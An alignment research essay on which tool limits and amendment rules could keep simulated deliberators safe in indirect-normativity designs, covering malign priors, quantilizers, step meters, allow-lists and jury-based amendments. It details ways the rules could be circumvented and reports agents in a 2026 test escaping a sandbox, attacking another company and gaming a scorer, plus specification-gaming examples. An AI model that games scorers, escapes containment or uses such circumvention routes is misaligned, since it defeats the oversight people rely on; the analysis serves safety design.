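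A program containing a foreign civilization could outweigh a straightforward description of Ines's data, because the straightforward description has to include where the data are. Suppose that takes 200 bits, on top of the laws of her world. A rival program might need about as many bits for its own laws, plus 50 to specify which part of its universe to read. Its inhabitants don't know which user they are addressing, so they must divide their effort. Dividing it equally among 2¹⁰⁰ likely users adds another 100 bits. The rival is then effectively 50 bits shorter and has about 10¹⁵ times the weight. If they have to divide it among 2¹⁶⁰ users, the straightforward description has 1,024 times the weight. I made up all these numbers, and nobody knows the real ones.

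One reply is that reasoning with the universal prior is correct. If the prior implies that somebody in a simulation is probably producing the data, people should believe this too, and there is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes starting from that position and later giving up part of it. A reader commented that the problem may have more to do with decisions than beliefs, since a person can suspect that simulators are at work and still refuse to do what they want. Ines could refuse too, if she knew which predictions to distrust. Even if she reasoned flawlessly, she would be taking moral advice from a text that somebody wrote to influence her.

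The argument also depends on unlimited computation. Hubinger points out that it concerns a limit no computer can reach and that faster approximations could be completely fine. Another comment on the change-of-mind post favors a version that cuts programs off after a set time, which makes only a limited number more mistakes than any efficient predictor. T weakens this defense because it can run slow programs to the end, but the designers can restore it by capping each program's steps. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per person, simulating the thoughts of ten billion people over a thousand years takes about 3 × 10³⁵ operations. A cap of 10³⁰ steps would therefore exclude a program that simulated such a civilization this way, but not one that simulated a few clever individuals. However, a program that skips their evolution has to describe them directly, which makes it longer.

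Restricting what Ines builds wouldn't be enough, because the designers have already used a search over programs to define H. If the simplest program that fits the data about her contained somebody else, the person at the keyboard would not be Ines. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* calls this a strong crux for schemes that design an AI's goal, since they need a source of hypotheses. It mentions priors that penalize the logarithm of a program's running time. Under such a prior, a program that takes 10³⁰ steps loses about 100 bits, but a benign program that simulates Ines's whole world to find her would lose a similar amount.

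### Three ways to word the ban

Designers could define what they are banning by what a program is, how it works, or what it searches through.

| Wording | Can T apply it? | What Ines loses |
|---|---|---|
| By property: no program that is an optimizer | No, because it is semantic | Most useful programs, if T demands a proof that each one qualifies |
| By method: no training, evolution or program search above N candidates | Yes, if every candidate passes through an instruction that T counts | Designs that only a large search would find, and brute-force proofs |
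| By domain: search only over abstract objects, such as proofs or board positions | Yes, if T supplies both the format of the objects and the scoring rule | Nearly all automated search for designs and arguments |

The property wording comes closest to what the designers want, but it has the same problem with Rice's theorem as a ban on agents. It also covers many programs that nobody fears, such as a route planner that searches for the shortest road, or the standard method of fitting a line to scattered measurements by minimizing the total error. Ines could promise not to build "a dangerous optimizer", but that would not be enough for T, which needs something it can count.

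The method wording sets a numerical limit. T can't recognize training in an arbitrary program, since a loop that adjusts figures might be training a network or balancing the garden accounts. T can enforce the limit if Ines has to submit each candidate through one special instruction and can't write her own loop. If she can write loops, the rule amounts to a compute budget. With a limit of a million candidates, her search for the best draft would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning a bad answer. The same limit would restrict her harmless proof searcher much more, since with an alphabet of a hundred symbols, a million candidates is roughly every string of up to three characters.

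A ban worded by domain would still allow the proof searcher. T would provide one instruction that searches for valid proofs and another that searches for winning moves in a game, each with its own fixed test of success. These searches can be any size, because more searching can't make an invalid proof valid. Ines would lose automated help with bridges, vaccines and constitutions, and with finding the best argument for a moral theory, but she and her copies could still work on these themselves.

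Even this rule has a loophole. Ines could ask for a proof that some program of under a million characters scores at least 95% on her test for assistants. The obvious way to prove this is to produce such a program, so the proof may contain an assistant much like the one she trained. Hubinger noticed a similar problem with STEM AI, a plan to train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics so that it never learned to model people. Such a system might think only about those problems and still create another model that thought about other things. T can hide the proof and report only whether one exists, but Ines can then recover the program by asking about it one character at a time. To close the loophole, T must refuse to run what she recovers, which means running only programs on an allow-list.

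Designers might want to widen the domain so that Ines can search for designs inside a simulated piece of physics. That is also an abstract object, and influencing the people watching would not improve the search's score, because only events in the simulated world affect it. Getting usable designs from the search is harder. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists searches that produced results nobody wanted. Simulated creatures bred to walk fast grew long legs and fell over. Others moved by exploiting errors in how the program handled collisions, which gave them free energy. A search is also constrained only by the requirements in its scoring rule, which can omit many that an engineer would respect but never think to write down.

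Real systems have also broken out of their domains. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. T has no neighboring computers to attack, but a test on an abstract subject doesn't confine a trained system's behavior to that subject.

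### Quantilizers

Under a domain rule, Ines gets no help choosing among drafts. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a milder kind of search that would restore some of that help. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the drafts Ines might write on an ordinary day. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. It imitates her when q is 1 and becomes an optimizer as q approaches zero.

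The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive.

1. Let γ(a) be the probability that Ines would write draft a.
2. The quantilizer throws away everything outside the best fraction q, so the remaining drafts have a total probability of q.
3. To bring the total back to 1, it multiplies the probability of each remaining draft by 1/q.
4. No draft is then more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Therefore

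expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from an ordinary draft.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) limits expected harm to 10 times the ordinary level when q is 0.1, and 100 times when q is 0.01. This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. Any single draft could be the harmful one, so a method with this guarantee can't make any draft more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. The best it can do is put as much probability as possible on the highest-scoring drafts.

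In the invented example, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would have a one-in-a-million chance of returning a bad answer, whereas a search through a trillion drafts would almost certainly return one.

T could provide something very similar without defining an optimizer. It could run H a hundred times on the same question, with different random input each time, and return the draft with the highest grade. A particular draft can be returned only if H writes it in one of those runs, so its chance of being returned is at most a hundred times its chance of being written in a single run. This is a syntactic rule, as long as T offers no other way to search.

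The guarantee limits good surprises as much as bad ones. If Ines has one chance in a trillion of thinking of the decisive argument in a day, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises this to at most one in ten billion. The quantilizer supplies less than seven bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. It would produce her best ordinary work more often, but hardly anything she couldn't have written herself.

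A quantilizer's safety also depends on the trusted distribution. A common objection to systems that aim for "good enough" is that they might build an optimizer, since an optimizer's results would certainly be good enough. MIRI answers that a quantilizer won't do this if that step would be bizarre under the distribution. But Ines set up a training run on the first Friday, so the step isn't bizarre for her. The designers would have to use the quantilizer only for written drafts and keep T from running any programs in them.

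### What the tests found

Carey worked out when the guarantee is worth having. He divided an action's true value into the score the designers wrote down and a remainder that the score leaves out. If the remainder can be very bad but never better than some fixed amount, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If the remainder has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

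A verdict on what an AI should value probably belongs to the unlimited case, since it might be far better or worse than any score suggests. Taylor had noted a related weakness in quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have extremely good or bad results, because they can keep the extra risk but lose the benefit that used to balance it.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video games. In one, a figure was supposed to hop forward for as long as possible, but the score measured only how far it leaned forward. An optimizer trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. In another, a car was supposed to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded being far to the right, so the optimizer parked on the right-hand hill. In the third, a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced forever.

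The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, and they beat the optimizer in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. These small experiments used imperfect copies of human play, so they are weak evidence about drafts by exact copies of Ines. Still, they leave open whether she would gain much from quantilizing compared with asking one copy and accepting the answer. The reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

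### A limit on uses

The guarantee covers a single use, and a long deliberation would include many. Suppose one ordinary draft in a million would do serious harm. With q = 0.01, the risk is at most one in 10,000 for each use. If every use reaches that bound and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful draft in n uses is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Uses | Chance of at least one harmful draft |
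|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

Ines would reach 10,000 uses in 27 years if she asked for one draft a day. To keep the total risk to about 1% over a thousand years of daily use, the harm would have to occur in fewer than one ordinary draft in three billion. A smaller q makes each draft better but uses up the allowed risk faster. T can count uses as easily as it counts steps, so the designers could allow her a hundred uses and let her decide which questions to use them on.

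The table doesn't cover harm that comes from a combination of drafts, and the risk of such harm can grow much faster. Suppose a quantilizer picks two numbers between 0 and 1, each scored by its own value, and draws each at random from the top eighth. Harm occurs only when both numbers are in the top eighth. Ordinary choices would both land there one time in 64, but the quantilizer's always do, so harm becomes 64 times as likely, rather than the eight times one might expect from q = 1/8.

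Taylor gave a more alarming example. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each trade is at most twice as likely as it would be under the coin toss, but the trades together could encode a hostile AI. She thought separate quantilized choices were usually harmless, but had no condition that would allow the ordinary cases and rule out this one.

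The remedy is to quantilize the whole series as one choice. In the two-number example, this brings the worst case back down to a factor of eight and lowers the average combined score from 1.88 to 1.67. Ines would have to rank complete plans for the deliberation before starting it, which she can hardly do.

No one knows how often her ordinary drafts would do serious harm, either. Someone would have to check several million drafts to confirm a rate of one in a million, and neither Ines nor her copies would recognize the most dangerous ones.

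## Combining the limits and deciding who may lift them

The main argument for setting no limits at all is that the designers of a rule will know less than the people who have to live under it. The designers may spend a few years deciding which programs are dangerous, while Ines may have a thousand. If they forbid something she turns out to need, she can't ask them for an exception.

Christiano's 2012 design set no limits on what the simulated deliberators could build. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that the simulated process "does whatever it likes", which could include simulating the AI outside, and then outputs a number. Leake similarly leaves QACI's user to decide what follows each round. When someone asked why QACI didn't build in a scheme like HCH, Leake answered that it was unclear how to design one, and that the user could do so from inside the simulation, with as much time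 as she liked.

People also use many tools they don't understand without losing their judgment. In a later exchange, Christiano said he was happy to trust his own future reasoning even though his future self would use a toaster or a physics textbook made by someone else. His critic replied that we know from long experience that such things are harmless. A textbook might contain subtle mistakes that nobody today could exploit, but a superintelligent AI might be able to. Christiano didn't trust every tool either. A SAT solver finds values that make a logical formula true, and anyone can check its answer, but answers picked by an arbitrarily powerful adversary didn't seem safe to him for any purpose.

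Even in QACI, the designers can't let the user write whatever she wants. If she answers a yes-or-no question with the formula "the opposite of what this whole process answers", neither yes nor no can be the process's answer. One commenter concluded that the designers must give her a mathematical language weaker than the one in which they define the process. So they have to set some limits whether or not they care about assistants.

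### Simulating the AI outside

Several people in the 2012 discussion wanted safeguards. One argued that the designers should concentrate on keeping the research inside the process healthy and preventing anyone there from building a hostile AI. On this view, they shouldn't over-engineer the process, because it exists to do philosophical research that nobody yet knows how to do. A more specific proposal was that the process should take no input, output its result blindly, and never run the AI outside.

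This last rule exists because the AI aims for a high U, and some definitions of U are much easier to satisfy than others. If Ines simulates the AI, the simulation does what the real AI would do in its place. The real AI can therefore influence her by being the sort of AI whose simulation persuades or threatens her. It might have a policy of doing great harm unless she chooses an easy definition. Decision theorists call this influence *acausal*, because no signal passes between the two. The commenter who raised the problem thought it a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. The reply was that the AI can't influence someone who doesn't look at it, so Ines should treat it like any other program she has reason to fear.

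Christiano answered that she would let the AI in once she was powerful enough, because that is how she controls it. Another commenter took him to mean that the ban was only a safety heuristic, which wiser deliberators might drop once they understood enough theory to study the AI safely.

That is a good reason to let Ines lift the ban eventually, but nobody can tell from it when she is ready. She would also feel ready if a bad argument had just persuaded her.

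The ban is a greater handicap in Christiano's design, where Ines controls the AI by finding out what it would do, than in QACI, where she never has to watch it. T can't enforce the ban by blocking the AI by name, because Ines could rewrite the AI's code until T no longer recognized it. An allow-list would keep the AI out without naming it. Ines could still think about what the AI would do, and the designers would have to rely on her promise not to.

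### Delegating one day at a time

By 2021 Christiano was working on a version that keeps the deliberators close to ordinary life. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mainly about how to make an AI report honestly what it knows, such as whether somebody has tampered with a camera. An appendix supposes that this works and uses the honest answers to define a goal. With Ines as the user, it goes roughly like this:

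1. The AI considers many possible futures, and most of them contain a version of Ines as she would be tomorrow.
2. She asks the AI about these versions and picks the one she would most trust to decide for her. She judges only ordinary matters, such as whether that woman is safe and has eaten.
3. The AI predicts whom that woman would pick in turn, and continues in this way for a very long sequence.
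4. It takes the action that it expects the last person in the sequence to like best.

This version doesn't ban anything. Anyone in the sequence can delegate to another person or to a machine, and Christiano and colleagues expect later people to build all kinds of tools, including AI. The protection comes from gradual change, because by default each person hands over to someone only slightly different from herself.

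Small errors could still add up. If one delegation in 100,000 went badly and irreparably wrong, the chance of getting through a thousand years of daily delegation without such a failure would be about 3%. The appendix accepts this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, since people already shape their future selves day by day with no guarantee of ending up anywhere good.

Its treatment of manipulation is more useful to someone writing a rule. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows Ines a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She might look back and find no point at which anything went wrong. But if she had instead seen one of a thousand other advertisements that seemed just as harmless beforehand, she would almost certainly have thought the paperclips a bad idea. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest comparing many versions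 of a person who looked equally trustworthy at the start, and distrusting a conclusion that one version reaches but hardly any others do.

This test can also reject the right answer. If people went slowly mad in most kinds of air, the test would treat the few who breathed normal air as outliers. The appendix proposes correcting for this by favoring the conditions people are used to, and describes the whole idea as a best guess that needs much more work.

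Christiano later gave his reasons for the change. An AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about a definition as abstract as the one from 2012. People alone with an unlimited computer are also very unlike real people, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. Ideally, he wanted nobody in the process to be able to tell that they were helping to decide what the AI should value.

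That last wish creates a difficulty. Suppose a woman late in the sequence realizes that something went wrong long before her time. If she reports it, the AI may choose a different future in which she never exists, so she has a reason to keep quiet. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

ARC's version needs living people and an AI that protects them while they think, so it can't simply replace a simulated deliberation. But its small steps and its comparison of groups that differ only by chance would work on T.

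### A sample rule

The rule below is for Christiano's setting, in which Ines has a screen, a keyboard and T. The numbers are illustrative, and the tools' limit of 10²² steps turns out to be much too high.

1. T has separate meters for people and tools. The deliberators get a million years of experience between them, and their programs get 10²² steps. Without the people's meter, enough copies could carry out by hand a program that the allow-list forbids. A million years of hand calculation would run an adviser with human abilities for about three thousandths of a second.
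2. T runs H unedited, and never more than a thousand copies at once. An edited copy would be a new program that had slipped past the allow-list. The cap also makes the million years last for at least a thousand, so the group can't rush through an amendment and finish before anyone has found the flaw in it.
3. T runs any other program only if it is on a list or comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification on the list. The list starts with a text editor, a search function, a calculator for tables of numbers, a routine that fits curves to data, and a proof checker. Every copy can read a record of what the others run. The allow-list makes up for the size of the tools' meter, since 10²² steps could otherwise run a finished adviser for 116 days.
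4. The curve-fitting routine adjusts at most a hundred numbers at a time, and nobody may add a training program to the list. Without this ban, the routine could train an assistant and the allow-list would permit it. T can limit its own routine. People have to recognize a training program that somebody proposes under another name.
5. The verdict is a formula that scores the AI's possible actions, and two-thirds of the copies must sign it. It may contain only listed programs and the AI's own predictions of what an action would lead to. Otherwise Ines could define the score as "whatever the best program on my test would say" and adopt the opinion of an assistant that T had refused to run. If the million years run out first, a text that the designers wrote in advance becomes the verdict.
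6. The deliberators may add to the list or double the tools' meter, but only through a fixed procedure, and they may change nothing else. The designers are bound to leave some harmless programs off the list. If the group had no legitimate way to add them, its members would have every reason to look for loopholes.

### One attempt to build an assistant

In the fortieth year, Ines wants a tool to summarize the group's notes. She submits the training program from her first week, and T returns an error because the program isn't on the list. The curve-fitting routine is no use to her either, because it adjusts a hundred numbers at a time and even a small language model has many millions.

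Then she notices that the calculator multiplies whole tables of numbers. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying such tables, comparing the result with a target, and adjusting the numbers a little. She can do this herself by pasting each result into the next calculation. Suppose one round of adjustment takes a thousand uses of the calculator and training takes a hundred thousand rounds. At ten seconds per use, one copy would finish in about 32 years.

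T has run only the calculator, so neither the allow-list nor the ban on training has stopped her. The people's meter has barely moved, at 32 years out of a million. With 10²² steps available over those 32 years, the calculator can do a hundred trillion operations every ten seconds. The million-year limit seemed safe because a person working by hand manages perhaps one multiplication in that time.

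Ines can also use the proof checker to run a program. To check the statement "given this question, this program's reply begins with the letter T", the checker may have to work through the program's calculation. She can try each letter in turn, keep the one the checker accepts, and then do the same for the next letter of the reply. Even the text editor's find-and-replace can run a program if someone applies it enough times to a long enough text.

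An allow-list doesn't let the designers set a generous meter, as they had hoped, because almost any useful tool can serve as part of a computer. They should cut the tools' meter to something like 10¹⁷ steps, about a day's work for a good laptop. An adviser with human abilities could then talk for less than two minutes in the whole deliberation, and the group could not train one. If each copy writes a million characters a year, the group could still search its whole archive about 100,000 times, but it would lose large simulations and nearly all automated proof search.

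The allow-list is still worth having under the smaller meter. Without it, Ines could submit a small program that determined which notes each copy saw first, and nobody would notice it running. The allow-list makes her carry out the program's steps by hand, one tool at a time, and her colleagues can see in the record that she has spent years multiplying tables.

### Who may amend the rule

One of Christiano's critics argued that a group reflecting at length would be hard to predict, and expected any such group to adopt rules for itself and ways to back out of them. An amendment procedure makes the group even harder to predict, because the AI outside has to predict the votes as well as the arguments. That is a reason to allow few amendments and to keep each one simple.

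The copies taking part shouldn't decide alone whether to lift a limit. Suppose a bad argument has convinced 700 of the thousand copies that only a certain program can settle ethics. As places fall vacant, those 700 can fill them with new copies that have read only their side's papers, and soon have a larger majority.

A jury of fresh copies makes this harder. Once two-thirds of the group has proposed an amendment, T starts a hundred copies of Ines as the designers first recorded her. The copies have a month to read the cases for and against the amendment, without speaking to one another. Ninety of them must approve it. The group members who voted against the amendment write the case against it, because a captured majority would write a weak one. The amendment takes effect only if a second jury approves it fifty years later, after reading any objections people have found in the meantime.

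The delay matters most for proposals that look harmless. A captured majority would ask for a new specification rather than an assistant, perhaps for a program that "puts documents in a helpful order", and its definition would allow far more than it seems to. A juror with a month might miss this, but an opponent with fifty years has a fair chance of finding it.

The majority could also keep calling new juries until one approved its amendment. If a jury wrongly approved a bad amendment one time in a hundred, a majority that could call a new jury every month would have a 63% chance of success after a hundred tries. Limiting it to one proposal every fifty years would give it twenty tries in a thousand years and reduce the chance to 18%. Requiring two juries would cut this to about 0.2% if their errors were independent, but they aren't, because every juror is the same woman reading much the same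 papers.

The size of each change needs a limit too. If the group could double the tools' meter every fifty years indefinitely, the meter would be back above 10²² steps after 850 years. With at most five doublings, it would stop at about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, still fewer than an adviser would need to speak for an hour.

Removing a program from the list should require the same votes as adding one. If a simple majority could tighten the rule at any time, a captured majority could remove the search function just when its critics needed to find an old argument. A smaller group could have the right to suspend a program for a year, which would be long enough to investigate it.

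Since Ines's copies share her blind spots, the designers might also run ten separate deliberations, each with a tenth of the million years. The groups would differ at first only by accidents, such as which book each copy opened first, and would have no contact with each other. An amendment would need the support of seven groups. This applies ARC's test for manipulation, because an argument that took hold in one group by chance is unlikely to do so in six others. A brilliant idea that only one group had would also fail, and a mistake that Ines makes under all conditions would pass.

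The designers then have to combine ten verdicts. A similar question came up about QACI, where the AI is unsure which description of the world, and so which version of the user, is correct. Leake would average the scores from the different possibilities. A commenter objected that if 5% of the possibilities were malign, averaging would let them influence the outcome. Picking one possibility at random would give a 95% chance of avoiding them. With ten groups, averaging is also risky because a single captured group could give its favorite action an enormous score. A designer could avoid this by having each group rank the actions instead of scoring them.

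Deliberators who need more than the rule allows can also hand the question back to the people outside. Leake points out that the user's formula can favor actions that lead to a corrigible assistant, which would help living people work out a better scheme. Ines could do this if she can't settle ethics with a calculator and a thousand copies of herself. A strict rule is therefore less limiting than it first appears.

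It also creates a risk that no limit on tools can remove, because a captured group could write a verdict that rewards the AI outside for building the program that T refused to run. The verdict should therefore also go before two juries, with the same fifty years between them.

### The limits side by side

The table compares the four limits and the sample rule on the two tests. The tools-only rule has two rows, one for verified tools and one for non-agentic tools.

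| Limit | What reflection it costs | Can T enforce an exact version? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | Large searches and simulations, and nearly all automated work if the cap is low enough to exclude advisers | Yes, by counting steps, but the right number is a guess |
| Copies only | Nothing in principle if the number of copies is unlimited; nearly all large calculations once there is a cap | Yes, with one instruction and a count |
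| Verified tools only | Any help that nobody can specify formally, including summaries and advice | Yes, for specifications on a list; nobody has one for honest advice |
| Non-agentic tools only | Delegation, and much automation if T shows predictions only to people | Not from a definition of "agent"; yes, if T supplies one fixed kind of predictor, which nobody has yet shown to work at scale |
| No open-ended optimizers | Automated search for designs and arguments | Not from a definition of "optimizer"; yes, if T supplies the only searches |
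| Sample rule, with 10¹⁷ steps | Large simulations, most proof search and all trained advisers | Yes, except that people must judge each amendment and the verdict |

Every limit that T can enforce is either a numerical cap or a list. With a list, the deliberators lose whatever its writers forgot to include, though amending the list can partly fix this. The loss from a low cap is harder to repair, because raising the cap enough to allow a climate model would also allow an adviser.

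### Trying a rule on real people

A research group could test a week of reflection, though nobody can test a thousand years of it. The group could put eight volunteers in a house without internet access, with laptops that run only the listed programs. The volunteers would work on questions whose answers the organizers had sealed in an envelope, such as a hard mathematics problem. They would also have to sign a joint statement on a moral question they disagreed about when they arrived.

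Other groups would work under different rules, some with free use of an AI model. In half of those groups, the organizers would have secretly told the model to favor one side of the moral question. The volunteers would agree beforehand to take part knowing that someone might try to mislead them. If the biased model shifts the signed statements in groups with free use of it, the organizers can measure how much of the shift each limit removes. They could also pay one member of a group to get forbidden help, or to push a harmful amendment through, and see how long the others take to notice.

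The sealed answers would show part of how much ability a group loses under each rule, since a group without a proof searcher should solve fewer of the mathematical problems. The moral question has no sealed answer. One of Christiano's critics similarly objected to his plans because nobody can collect data on where ideal philosophical reasoning would end up, so nobody can check whether a method matches it. Christiano replied that he was aiming for less, a process that became more capable without bringing in bad optimization. A trial can look for that, because the organizers know which way the biased model was pushing.

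Some warning signs would appear even without a planted adviser. Members might sign a statement that they can't defend in their own words a month later. One person might write most of the amendments, or the group might spend more time getting round the rule than thinking about the question. Groups with the same members' notes and the same rule might also reach opposite conclusions because they had read the papers in a different order. Critics of extrapolated values have long suspected this would happen, since a person's mood when she first hears an argument can affect whether she comes to trust it.

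Trials of this kind can show that a rule is bad much more easily than they can show that it is good. If 30 groups finish without any of them being misled, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 groups with no failures. Running that many groups with copies of a language model could be inexpensive, but the copies imitate one another's misconduct in ways that people may not.

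Running more brief trials wouldn't reveal changes that build up over time. A volunteer who becomes slightly less patient each week will seem normal on the seventh day. The same critic feared that brief tests would make it especially hard to judge the long-run behavior of short-lived copies, because an argument changes a person in ways she can't write down, and each new copy starts without those changes.

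The volunteers also differ from Ines in what they know about their own position. They expect to go home on Sunday, and little depends on what they sign. Ines has a computer that is apparently unlimited, or one that stops at exactly 10¹⁷ steps, so she will soon work out that she is probably hypothetical. One participant in the 2012 discussion expected such a discovery to change his views on how much hypothetical people matter. The organizers can't reproduce that discovery in a house with eight volunteers, and it might affect what Ines writes in the verdict.
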